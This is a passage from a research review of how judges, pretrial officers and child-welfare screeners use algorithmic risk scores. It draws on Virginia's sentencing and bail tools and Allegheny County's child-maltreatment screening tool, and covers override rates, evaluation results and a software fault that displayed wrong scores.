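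Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities in sentencing, though the draft's estimates are also consistent with a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the low-risk recommendation. Black defendants there had higher scores, and judges were less likely to be lenient with a high-scoring Black defendant than with a white defendant who had the same score.

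### Whether leniency toward the young was a mistake

Leniency toward young defendants makes it harder to prevent crime with a given number of jail beds, because they reoffend more often and incarceration did prevent some offenses. The 2019 draft used the jump at the cutoff to estimate the effect of incarceration and found that people who were incarcerated had fewer new felony convictions for up to seven years after sentencing. That estimate covers defendants of all ages near the cutoff, so the effect on a 20-year-old could differ.

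But the law does not tell Virginia's judges to minimize reconvictions. They may decide that an immature person deserves less punishment for the same theft, and the score does not measure what a person deserves. The published article treats judges' leniency toward young defendants as a sign of "alternative objectives" rather than as proof of poor prediction. This seems the better reading, because judges have long been lenient toward the young and defend this on the grounds that they are less to blame. If judges had not realized that young people reoffend more, the scores should have reduced this leniency more than they did.

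The evidence isn't conclusive, since the cover sheet did not tell judges that a box was empty because of the defendant's age. Some judges may have thought that a young defendant with a short record was low-risk and that the form was wrong. They would then have been mistaken about the risk, even if they also had a good argument about blame.

The same defense does not apply to the longer sentences for Black defendants. Hidden information about risk does not seem to explain them either, because the gap was just as large when Stevenson and Doleac also controlled for their own risk model, which included race as a predictor. Judges' discretion protected young defendants, but it also allowed a racial difference that nobody has justified.

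Stevenson and Doleac argue that studies such as Kleinberg and colleagues' may have counted judges' decisions as prediction errors when the judges were pursuing other aims. This is a serious problem for forecasts of what a risk score could achieve at sentencing, but less so for the mid-Atlantic bail study, where Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the tool even among defendants of similar age.

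### How often judges used the recommendation

In the nonviolent tool's first years, judges diverted 44 percent of the people it recommended for diversion. Garrett and Monahan found almost the same rate in the year ending June 2016:

| Year to June 2016 | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Received an alternative sentence | 1,433 (42%) | 941 (23%) |
| Did not receive one | 1,963 (58%) | 3,079 (77%) |

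The share of low-risk defendants who received alternative sentences ranged from 7 to 85 percent, depending on the judge. The statewide figure was 49 percent in the year to June 2025, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission.

Adherence has therefore not fallen sharply. The 2019 draft reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, as they did in Kentucky, but a score can lose influence while adherence stays the same. The 2025 figures show that judges imposed a recommended alternative in 24 percent of the 4,225 assessed cases, which seems to meet the legislature's goal. But many of those defendants might have received the same sentence without the tool, and a third of the alternatives were jail terms in place of prison.

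Judges share sentencing decisions with prosecutors. About 90 percent of Virginia's felony cases in 2025 ended in guilty pleas, and many plea agreements specify the sentence. Officials sometimes skip the risk form in such cases. The form was missing for about 1,000 eligible defendants in 2016, and prosecutors had prepared the paperwork for 83 percent of those defendants.

### Why some judges ignored it

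Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought judges should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing people for drug and property crimes. But only about half said they always or almost always considered the risk assessment tool's result, and about a third said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge who paid little attention to the forms added, "I also don't go to psychics." New judges' training on the tool consisted of two slides.

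The most common practical complaint was a lack of alternatives to jail. Seven in ten judges rated local options such as drug or mental health treatment as less than adequate, and three-quarters said they would sentence differently if more were available. One judge reported a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. In a related analysis, Garrett and Monahan found that judges imposed more alternatives to jail in districts with more treatment services. This supports the judges' account, though those districts may differ in other ways.

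A shortage of treatment can't explain every refusal. Nearly half of the low-risk defendants who received an alternative in 2016 went to jail instead of prison, and a jail sentence requires no treatment program. Judges also gave alternatives to 941 higher-risk people and refused them to 1,963 low-risk people. Some of the higher-risk people may have lived where programs had room, but others probably benefited from the same concern for youth or other circumstances that the score leaves out.

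If judges had to give a written reason for refusing a low-risk defendant an alternative, the recommendation would become a weak default. Six in ten judges thought the requirement would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it, some because of the extra paperwork. The commission has continued to revise the tool, and the agenda for its September 2025 meeting lists a proposed new risk assessment for fraud and larceny (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 2025).

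## What judges and pretrial officers do with scores in court

Virginia's sentencing records show how often judges refused to divert low-risk defendants, but Garrett and Monahan learned the judges' reasons only by asking them. Bail records also leave out judges' reasons, and they reveal little about the pretrial officers who prepare the scores and can change the result before a judge sees it. Researchers have therefore interviewed and observed both groups.

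### From the jail interview to the judge

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, describes how pretrial officers produce recommendations and sometimes alter them. Riley interviewed 74 people, 26 of them supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia; most were pretrial officers or supervisors, and 16 were public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings.

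Virginia's pretrial agencies all use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI). It is separate from the state's sentencing tools and, unlike the PSA, relies on an interview. If police have just jailed a defendant for a nonviolent felony, for example, people can change his result at several points.

Before a defendant can get a score, jail staff must bring him to an interview. Some pretrial officers suspected that, to avoid arranging interviews, jail staff falsely reported that defendants had refused them. The pretrial officer can also decide that a defendant is too intoxicated or hostile to interview. In either case he gets no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts treat a note about lack of cooperation as a mark against the defendant.

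If the interview goes ahead, the officer asks the defendant about his life outside jail. The *VPRAI Interview Guide* (2021) from Siskiyou County, California, which uses the same tool, has spaces for his address, job, caregiving duties, drug use and treatment. The officer then has to turn the answers into risk factors. Two officers in the same agency would disagree about whether a defendant who does odd jobs for 25 hours a week is employed. One told Riley that any work counted as employment if it took up 20 hours a week. The other said that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs didn't count.

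The officer can also change the answers after seeing the result. One officer described going back to "play with" employment and drug history when a defendant was close to the line between a favorable and an unfavorable recommendation. This usually made no difference, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the change. Riley gives only one example, but if the practice is common, comparisons of defendants just above and below the VPRAI's cutoffs would be unreliable.

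A grid called the Praxis combines the risk level with the type of charge and recommends release or detention. The officer can enter a different staff recommendation with a short written explanation. State guidelines say that officers should make these formal overrides in no more than 15 percent of cases. Officers can avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report, which the judge and prosecutor can read before the hearing.

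Officers gave Riley several reasons for not following the tool. One thought that a homeless person who used heroin every day was safer in jail, although the tool predicts missed court dates and arrests, not overdoses. Another never recommended bond for people facing child sex charges because of how it would look. A third recommended against bond in rape cases, fearing blame if the defendant raped someone else, and preferred to "let the judge override me."

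This fear of blame resembles the one in Albright's explanation of Kentucky's bail decisions, but here it discourages release. When the officer replaces a recommendation to release with one to detain, a judge who releases the defendant anyway is more exposed to blame.

Riley's interviews can't show how common these practices are. The 8 percent figure from the mid-Atlantic city covers only cases where officers formally departed from the tool, and nobody has a comparable figure for changed answers or persuasive notes.

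Dropping the interview removes only some of this discretion. The PSA counts prior violent convictions, for example, and someone has to decide which local crimes are violent. A pretrial manager in one rural county told Riley that counties in her state calculated PSA scores differently. Kentucky avoids much of this variation by calculating scores in state-run call centers. But its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, and these can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

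Since Riley's research, an act of April 8 (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) has replaced officers' duty to "investigate and interview" jailed defendants with a duty to conduct a risk assessment. The law no longer mentions an interview, though without one officers would struggle to complete a tool that includes questions about work and drug use.

### Why judges use some scores and set others aside

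*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges worked in four large urban courts in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West, each with a different tool, and made up 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court. The judges used scores selectively, when a score helped them cope with a shortage of time, the demands of the law or the fear of public criticism.

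Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and one judge received each report only when the clerk called the case. Another judge normally tried to work out why a score was high before accepting it, but relied on the number when there was no time to read the file. A third judge found very high and very low scores useful but got little from those in the middle.

The law required judges to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions they could. Many disregarded a score when they thought it misstated the danger. One judge rejected strict conditions for a 62-year-old accused of having a tenth of a gram of crack, because the high score came from a long criminal record. She also distrusted low scores in cases involving guns with high-capacity magazines. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was arguing for release on the basis of a low score and order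 detention because of the weapon.

*Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale in Chicago. Volunteers observed 167 detention hearings there in May and June 2025 for a network that had campaigned to end money bail in Illinois. About 30 percent of defendants had the lowest PSA score for missing court and one of the two lowest for a new arrest. Judges detained 59 percent of this group and put another 22 percent on electronic monitoring. Two-thirds of all the hearings concerned illegal gun possession, and judges often said that monitoring could not stop a defendant from getting another gun. The PSA does not count gun possession as such, so these judges were responding to something the score leaves out.

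Segal and colleagues conclude that judges did not appear to take the scores into account. The figures are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Illinois holds a detention hearing only when a prosecutor asks for one, so prosecutors had already picked out these low-scoring defendants as dangerous. Judges might have detained even more of them without the PSA.

Public criticism was the third pressure. Judges in the Southern court spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that could put them in the next day's edition. One judge admitted to citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. In most hearings Esthappan watched, judges began by saying that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When they departed from the tool, they habitually said "despite the risk score" and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

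The judge's admission about victims supports Albright's theory more directly than the anecdotes from New York and Milwaukee, because the judge describes using a score as protection from criticism, but it is one judge's account from a different court. Esthappan also argues that selective use helps judges justify punitive decisions. The interviews are good evidence of selective use, but weaker evidence that it mostly makes judges harsher. The judge who set aside the 62-year-old's high score was being lenient, and the judge who cited a score to a victim was resisting the victim's demand to lock someone up.

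Judges' trust in the staff also affected how they viewed the tool. Judges in the Southern court, who mostly didn't know the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, were more skeptical of the tool than judges elsewhere.

### Forming an impression before consulting the score

A judge who has already reached a view can treat the score as support when it agrees and explain it away when it doesn't. DeMichele and colleagues interpret their interviews using the "intuitive-override model" from *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007). In this model, judges usually decide by quick intuition and sometimes correct themselves by thinking the case through. "Override" means that a judge overrules his or her own first impression, not a tool's recommendation.

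Guthrie and colleagues based the model on reasoning puzzles and hypothetical cases given to trial judges. In one case, an absurd $10 million demand at a settlement conference influenced the damages that judges awarded, although it should have been irrelevant. Judges resisted their intuitions better when deciding whether police had probable cause for a search, perhaps because the question made them think about familiar case law. These experiments are evidence that judges rely on intuition, but none involved risk scores.

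DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a score could prompt judges to reconsider their intuitions, but their interviews with judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early show why it may not. Judges wanted to know the circumstances behind a record, such as whether someone who kept missing court was also addicted to drugs. Even a judge who was enthusiastic about the PSA would depart from it if the defendant had a known mental illness or faced a weapons charge. Another judge guessed that judges were right 50 percent of the time, the tool 60 percent, and the two together 80 percent. That guess is hard to reconcile with the mid-Atlantic results.

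These accounts fit the idea that judges form an impression before consulting the score, but DeMichele and colleagues did not test it. Interviews are also a poor way to test it, because people can't easily observe their own snap judgments. A better test would be to ask judges for a provisional decision before showing them the score, then count how often they change it.

To make scores more useful, DeMichele and colleagues propose training judges in what the tool predicts and how often it is wrong, explaining how the developers built it, and regularly reporting local results to the court. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, a 2025 experiment, suggests that changing a score's format will not be enough. The researchers gave hypothetical cases to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defense lawyers. Some saw a single probability, such as 40 percent, while others saw a range of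 30 to 50 percent. The format made no difference to their decisions, and participants interpreted the number subjectively or applied their own standards of risk.

Guthrie and colleagues recommend giving judges more time and having them use checklists and state their reasons before they announce a decision. They also suggest telling judges whether the defendants they released came back to court. Judges often lack this information, but it would not reveal unnecessary detentions, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Judges might therefore become stricter. One judge interviewed by DeMichele and colleagues wanted to see how often people with a given score return to court, which would at least remind judges that most releases go well.

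### What a recorded override rate leaves out

An override rate depends on which recommendation researchers compare with the judge's decision. Suppose that the VPRAI, if officers scored it exactly as the manual intends, would recommend release for 60 of 100 defendants. Officers change the answers for four of the 60, so the tool recommends detaining them, and formally override the recommendation to release another six. The judge detains all ten and follows the tool in the other 90 cases. These invented decisions produce three different counts:

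| Recommendation compared with the judge's decision | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Staff recommendation | 0 |
| Tool's recommendation as recorded | 6 |
| Tool's recommendation if scored by the manual | 10 |

These counts leave out defendants who never got a score because they weren't interviewed. If an officer's note persuades the judge to detain someone the tool recommended releasing, the override is recorded as the judge's alone. As with any measure of adherence, a judge who cites the score to support a decision already made counts as following it.

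Interviews and observation can reveal these hidden steps and the reasons for them, but not how often they occur or how they affect defendants. Esthappan acknowledges that the study relies on judges' own accounts and does not systematically measure effects on release. Judges may describe what they think they should do instead of what they actually do. Officers who admit to adjusting answers are more believable, since the admission doesn't make them look good, but others may do the same without saying so.

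Agencies could count some of the hidden changes by saving every version of the answers an officer enters. To measure how the changes affect defendants, researchers would still need to estimate what the judge would have decided if the officer had not changed the answers.

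## Allegheny County's adoption of a call screening score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) takes its inputs automatically from county records. Call screeners therefore have less room to influence the score than pretrial officers in Virginia, who can change a defendant's risk level by changing how they record his answers. But staff still make the screening decision, and supervisors often override the tool.

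### From a phone call to an investigation

Pennsylvania law sends reports of physical or sexual abuse to child protective services (CPS), and the county must investigate all of them. Reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use usually go to general protective services (GPS), the only track where staff use the AFST. The county can investigate a GPS referral or close it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) counts 15,768 referrals in 2017, 11,751 of them GPS.

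A referral typically takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. The screener questions the caller, may contact a school or doctor, and looks up the family in county records. The screener then rates the child's risk and safety, each on a three-point scale, before running the AFST. After seeing the result, the screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. In some cases a worker visits the home first, which the county calls a field screen.

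Investigators never see the score. An ethical review before the launch warned that a high score might lead people to look for evidence confirming it, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). Withholding the score also helps researchers, because the score then cannot directly influence an investigator's decision to open a case. The score can still affect who loses a child, because it influences which families the county investigates.

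### How the county calculates the score

The county hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology that included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. They built the model from about 77,000 records of children named in referrals between April 2010 and July 2014. Its inputs came from the county's data warehouse, which combines child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and public benefits records. The formula does not use race, though some inputs are correlated with it.

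Version 1, which the county launched in August 2016, made two predictions for each child. One was the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. The other was the chance of a new referral within two years if it did not. Each prediction became a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score for any child on the referral. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give an example with two siblings:

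| | Removal score | Re-referral score |
|---|---|---|
| Older child | 12 | 15 |
| Younger child | 7 | 11 |

The screener would see 15. Version 2 dropped the re-referral prediction, so the same referral would get a 12 if the removal scores stayed the same. The developers dropped the prediction because custody disputes can produce many calls without serious abuse, and because screeners often didn't think referrals with high re-referral scores needed investigation.

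Each step on the scale covers 5 percent of the children's records, ranked by predicted risk. A child who scores 20 is in the riskiest 5 percent, but not necessarily at twice the risk of a child who scores 10. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of the records and a larger share of referrals, because each referral gets the highest score among its children.

Version 2 replaced Version 1 in December 2018, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Version 2 added birth records and the allegations in the current call, which screeners had asked for. It removed public benefits data and most mental health data, because the county's current records no longer matched those used to build the model. The new model used LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak predictors, and kept 126 of 451 candidate inputs.

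Version 2 of the AFST ranked a child whom a court later removed above one who stayed at home about 76 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for Virginia's nonviolent sentencing tool was 58 percent. The AFST's developers first reported 77 to 78 percent for Version 1, but they had put some siblings in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, which made the test too easy. A corrected test of a close copy of Version 1 gave 74 percent.

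Because of the selective labels problem, these figures cover only children whom the county investigated. Removal also depends partly on the agency's own decisions, although a judge must order it, so Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the scores against hospital records. Children on high-risk referrals had 1.46 times the odds of later hospital treatment for an abusive injury. As a control, they looked at cancer, which the score should not predict, and found odds 1.23 times as high, with a range of 0.95 to 1.61. That range includes 1.46, so the control is too imprecise to rule out that high-scoring children simply use hospitals more.

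### From a "mandatory" flag to two defaults

The rules attached to the score changed along with the model:

| Rules | Default: investigate | Default: close |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, from 2016 | "Mandatory" flag if a removal score was 18 or higher | None |
| Version 2, as introduced | "High-risk protocol" if the score was 18 or higher and a child was under 16 | "Low-risk protocol" if the score was 10 or lower and all children were at least 12 |
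| Rules in 2024 | Same | "Low-risk protocol" if the score is 12 or lower and all children are at least 7 |

The "mandatory" flag was already a default, because a supervisor could still close the referral. Version 2 gave this protocol a less misleading name and added a second protocol, which makes closing the referral the default. When either protocol applies, the screener sees its label instead of a numerical score. For other referrals, the screener sees the score on a colored scale, with no recommendation.

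Supervisors can override both defaults, but must explain in writing why they are closing a high-risk referral. When Vaithianathan and colleagues described the new protocols in April 2019, the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of referrals and the low-risk protocol covered 4 percent. The later rules raised the score limit and lowered the age limit for the low-risk protocol, which made more families eligible for it.

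Chouldechova and colleagues reported a decision to lower the flag's threshold from 18 to 16 in the redesign. The change could have flagged many more families, but Version 2 kept the threshold at 18.

### What the county wanted to fix

The developers' analysis of past referrals found that staff had investigated 48 percent of those with the lowest risk, and only 1 percent of those investigations led to a child's removal from home within two years. Staff had closed the referrals of one in four of the highest-risk children without investigating, and nine in ten of those children were referred again within two years. Courts removed half of the highest-risk children whom the county did investigate.

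In a 2024 review of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that the AFST was meant to help staff miss fewer children in danger, investigate fewer families where maltreatment was unlikely, and use the available records more consistently. Screeners already had access to these records but did not have time to read everything about every person on a referral.

The figures are good evidence that staff could sort referrals better. Some closures of high-scoring referrals may still have been right, because the model ranked families by their histories, while staff also had to judge the current allegation. A repeat call also doesn't prove harm, as the developers recognized when they dropped re-referral from the score.

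### How often staff followed the flag

The county published what happened to GPS referrals under Version 1 from December 2016 to November 2018:

| Category | Staff investigated | Investigators then opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |

Adherence to the flag was therefore 61 percent, and 63 percent in the first full year. The last column rises only slightly with the score, perhaps because staff investigated low-scoring families mainly when the allegation was serious. Investigators would then have found problems in many of those homes too.

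Chouldechova and colleagues give a different figure for the same flag. They report that supervisors overrode it in nearly one in four cases, which seems to imply adherence of about 75 percent. Their data cover 11,157 referrals from roughly the tool's first year, beginning in August 2016. The different period probably explains little of the gap, since the county's own figure for the first full year was only 63 percent.

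The denominators probably explain more. Chouldechova and colleagues count four results: investigated, closed, already active (the family had an open case) and pending or unknown. A referral in either of the last two groups is not an override, but it is not a new investigation either. If supervisors closed 25 of every 100 flagged referrals, the county's 61 percent is consistent with either of these breakdowns:

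| What the county's 61 percent might count | Investigated | Closed | Already active, pending or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 flagged referrals | 61 | 25 | 14 |
| Only those investigated or closed | 39 | 25 | 36 |

In the second row, 39 is 61 percent of the 64 referrals that staff either investigated or closed. The first row requires fewer active and pending cases, but the county says that staff screened out more than a third of the highest-risk children, which fits the second row better. In both rows, the override rate for the same decisions is 25 percent by one count and 39 percent by the other.

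The evidence conflicts on how much the flag changed decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the share of referrals closed fell sharply at a score of 18, the lowest score that triggered the flag, so the flag probably changed some decisions. But the county concluded in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model."

The screeners' own ratings predicted screening decisions much better than the score did. Chouldechova and colleagues multiplied the risk and safety ratings that screeners entered before seeing the AFST score, and found that decisions closely followed the result. The ratings had no clear relationship with the score, which the screeners' heavy reliance on the allegation helps explain, since Version 1 ignored it. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who co-wrote the paper, had helped build the tool, so they had little reason to exaggerate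 how often staff disregarded it.

The county thinks staff often rejected the flag because it applied to older children whose allegations, in the screeners' view, did not amount to abuse or neglect. For example, a teenager might score 20 because of a long history with the agency, even though the call is only about missed school. The county responds that such children do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, but acknowledges that other kinds of help might suit them better than an investigation. A supervisor who closes such a referral may therefore agree that the child is at risk but doubt that an investigation would help.

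Everyday problems also limited the tool's use. In late 2017, the hotline was short-staffed and calls were increasing, so screeners began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the AFST. Some calls they set aside as not serious turned out to have high scores a week or two later. The county says it was lucky to discover this, and has since monitored how long referrals wait. Calculation errors also gave staff some wrong scores in the first years.

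### The first Stanford evaluation

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to measure the tool's effects. It decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, so the researchers had to compare children referred before and after the tool's introduction. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they compared about 31,000 children named in GPS referrals between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 named between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months, when it produced a score only if the county already had a record of one of the children.

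The researchers' main measure was the accuracy of decisions to investigate. They counted a decision as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if it took none but received another referral about the child within 60 days. They counted a decision to close a referral without investigating as accurate if no new referral followed within 60 days.

| | Before the AFST | With the AFST |
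|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| Accurate decisions to investigate | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Accurate decisions to close | 85.0% | 84.2% |

The researchers also used an interrupted time series, the method Stevenson used for Kentucky. Accuracy among investigated children jumped by 10.2 percentage points when the tool came fully into use, then lost about 0.28 points a month relative to the earlier trend. The estimated gain after *t* months is

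10.2 − 0.28*t*,

or about 7 points after a year. The jump is clear in the data, but the fading could be due to chance. The simple averages differ by less than 4 points, partly because accuracy had already been falling slightly before adoption and the time series assumes that it would have continued to fall. After adjusting for differences between the children, the researchers estimated that the county made accurate decisions to investigate about 24 more children a month.

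Accuracy improved only for decisions to investigate. For decisions to close a referral, it may have fallen slightly, mostly for children aged 4 to 6. This could be because the county stopped requiring field screens for that age group when it introduced the AFST. Allegheny County's press release *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) announced more broadly that the tool and its policies had improved the accuracy of screening decisions.

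The share of children investigated had been falling before the county adopted the AFST, and the decline largely stopped when it did. So although the share was lower after adoption than before, the tool may have led to more investigations than there would otherwise have been.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also looked at the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period. If a common score makes decisions more consistent, these screeners' results should have become more alike. The researchers found no significant change, though with so few screeners they could have detected only a large one.

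### The second Stanford evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, examined the LASSO model using referrals from October 27, 2019 to October 2, 2020, with six months of follow-up. The comparison period was again January 2015 to July 2016. They treated referrals less than two weeks apart as one episode and calculated LASSO scores for children referred in the comparison period to compare families with similar risk.

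The investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points. The increase came from families who met the criteria for the high-risk protocol, while the rate fell in every lower-risk group. The county had wanted this pattern, and it is the best evidence that the tool and its rules changed who got investigated.

The results after an investigation are harder to interpret. The share of investigated GPS children for whom the county opened a case fell by a fifth. If staff had merely become better at choosing whom to investigate, this share should have risen, as the accuracy measure did in the first evaluation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore looked at CPS referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the family's score would be:

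| Change from 2015–16 | GPS, where staff used the tool | CPS, where the tool played no part |
|---|---|---|
| Case opened | −8 points (−20%) | −3.8 points (−18.4%) |
| Child removed within 180 days | −2.7 points (−33.4%) | −1.5 points (−33.3%) |

The share of the fall attributed to the AFST depends on whether the change in the CPS rate is measured in percent or in percentage points. Before the tool, about 40 percent of investigated GPS children had a case opened, compared with about 21 percent of CPS children. If other changes in the county reduced both rates by 18.4 percent, they account for 7.4 of the 8 points in the GPS group. If they reduced both rates by 3.8 percentage points, 4.2 points remain that could be attributed to the tool.

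The proportional comparison seems more reasonable because the two groups started from such different rates. By that comparison, the AFST accounts for almost none of the change in either row. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn against subtracting one group's change from the other's, since the tool might have affected later decisions in both groups. But they agree that other policies probably caused at least part of both declines.

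Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, the county's summary of the study, is more favorable to the tool. It attributes the fall in case openings to other policies, but says that the AFST and its accompanying policies may have contributed to the fall in removals. Its reason is that the fall in removals for CPS children was smaller and not statistically significant. This reasoning is weak, because the fall for CPS children was smaller in percentage points only because removals were less common in that group to begin with.

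The evidence on later referrals is more favorable to the tool. New referrals within 180 days fell by about 4 percent among GPS children who were investigated and 5 percent among those whose referrals the county had closed, but did not fall significantly among CPS children. People outside the agency make most referrals, so the score could not have produced this result simply by influencing staff.

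The researchers also found that later referrals leading to an open case became 34 percent more common after a GPS investigation and 41 percent less common after a closure. They took this as a sign that staff had become better at choosing which families to investigate. But screeners saw a new score when a family was referred again, and a family that scored high the first time would often score high again. That would make another investigation more likely, and a case can open only after an investigation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from staff responding to similar scores twice.

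Two other problems affect all of these results. The two periods are more than three years apart, and the pandemic began partway through the second, changing families' lives and the number of calls. The researchers adjusted for referrals after March 15, 2020, but said this could not fully remove the pandemic's effects. They concluded that the tool and the policies around it had "modestly improved" a range of outcomes.

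### Results against the county's aims

The second evaluation applied the same model to the periods before and after adoption, and found that staff investigated substantially more high-risk families after adoption. This comparison is fairer than one using the separate figures for each period, which make the county look worse after adoption. Staff had closed the referrals of one in four of the highest-risk children before adoption, while under Version 1 they failed to investigate 39 percent of flagged referrals. But the earlier figure came from 2010 to 2014, before a state law increased the number of reports, and probably included abuse cases that staff had to investigate.

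The county also came closer to its aim of leaving low-risk families alone. Staff investigated 31 percent of low-scoring referrals under Version 1, compared with 48 percent of the lowest-risk referrals in the developers' data. The overall investigation rate was also lower, so the tool does not account for the whole difference, but the second evaluation found that investigations of low-risk families declined even as total investigations rose.

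There is no evidence that the AFST made screeners more consistent with one another. Neither evaluation measured whether children suffered less abuse, because both relied on referrals, case openings and removals. Racial gaps in several of these outcomes narrowed.

### The tool in 2026

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services was still using the AFST in late October 2026, according to its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page says the score estimates a child's chance of "experiencing harm within two years," but the model predicts a narrower outcome, court-ordered removal.

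In 2019 the county considered giving scores to the managers and supervisors of investigations, because it thought too many high-risk families still received no services. As of its 2024 review, it still gave scores only to call screeners and their supervisors. According to the review, supervisors regularly override the two defaults. The county planned to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse, and was considering showing separate scores for different outcomes.

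## Wrong scores in Allegheny County, 2016 to 2017

When a supervisor overrides the AFST, researchers usually can't tell whether the supervisor or the score was wrong. This became easier to study because, for more than two years, a software fault sometimes made Allegheny County's system display a different score from the one the model should have produced. Researchers later recalculated the scores with corrected inputs and checked whether staff had followed the miscalculated ones.

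### How the fault changed the scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that some of the AFST's queries to the county's databases returned zeros instead of the real values. The model could therefore score a family with three earlier referrals and a parent who had been in jail as if it had no such history. The shown score is the number the screener saw, and the assessed score is the number the model gives with the correct inputs.

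Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) says that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. The Associated Press reported in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that the county confirmed it had displayed some wrong scores for more than two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' research review (2024) mentions the fault only in the tool's first year. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied August 2016 to December 2017.

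Wrong scores were common, but most of the errors were small. A 2022 revision of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, includes counts for 10,946 referrals after adoption:

| Shown score compared with assessed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Equal | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

The errors also affected the "mandatory" flag. Staff saw it on only 891 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it based on their assessed scores. Only 41 referrals had the flag when they should not have.

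Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, say that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals. Two of these researchers built the tool. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the counts unless most of the mismatches had another cause. Mismatches could also arise when details of a case changed between the call and the recalculation, for instance because staff later identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes usually affected the score less than the false zeros did.

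### Investigations before and after adoption

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied only decisions in which staff had both a score and a choice. They dropped the 7.5 percent of referrals with no score, the 19 percent that the law required the county to investigate, and then 19 percent of the remainder because the family was already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, which correspond to 27,575 records because many referrals named several children.

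Staff investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the county adopted the tool, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its staffing allows. The investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent among referrals whose assessed score called for a mandatory flag, but fell among those with low and moderate scores.

The 2022 revision found the same shift. The investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for referrals that should have had the flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the others. The revision's rates are higher throughout, so they are not directly comparable with those in the earlier version. The researchers also compared 2015 with the first half of 2016, before the tool existed, and found no similar shift, which makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation.

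The flag cannot explain the whole increase, because staff saw it on only 31 percent of the referrals that should have had it. Even if staff had investigated all of those and still investigated 65 percent of the rest, the combined rate would have been 76 percent, slightly below the actual 77. In fact, staff investigated these high-risk referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

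Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most referrals with a missing flag still showed fairly high scores, which could have alerted the screener. Introducing the tool may also have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. The result is still surprising, because Chouldechova and colleagues had found a sharp drop in closures at the score that triggered the flag.

### Errors of omission and commission

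Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a screener closes a referral about a child in danger after seeing a score of 6 that should have been 18. In an error of commission, a person acts on a false warning, as when staff investigate a family only because of a mistaken flag.

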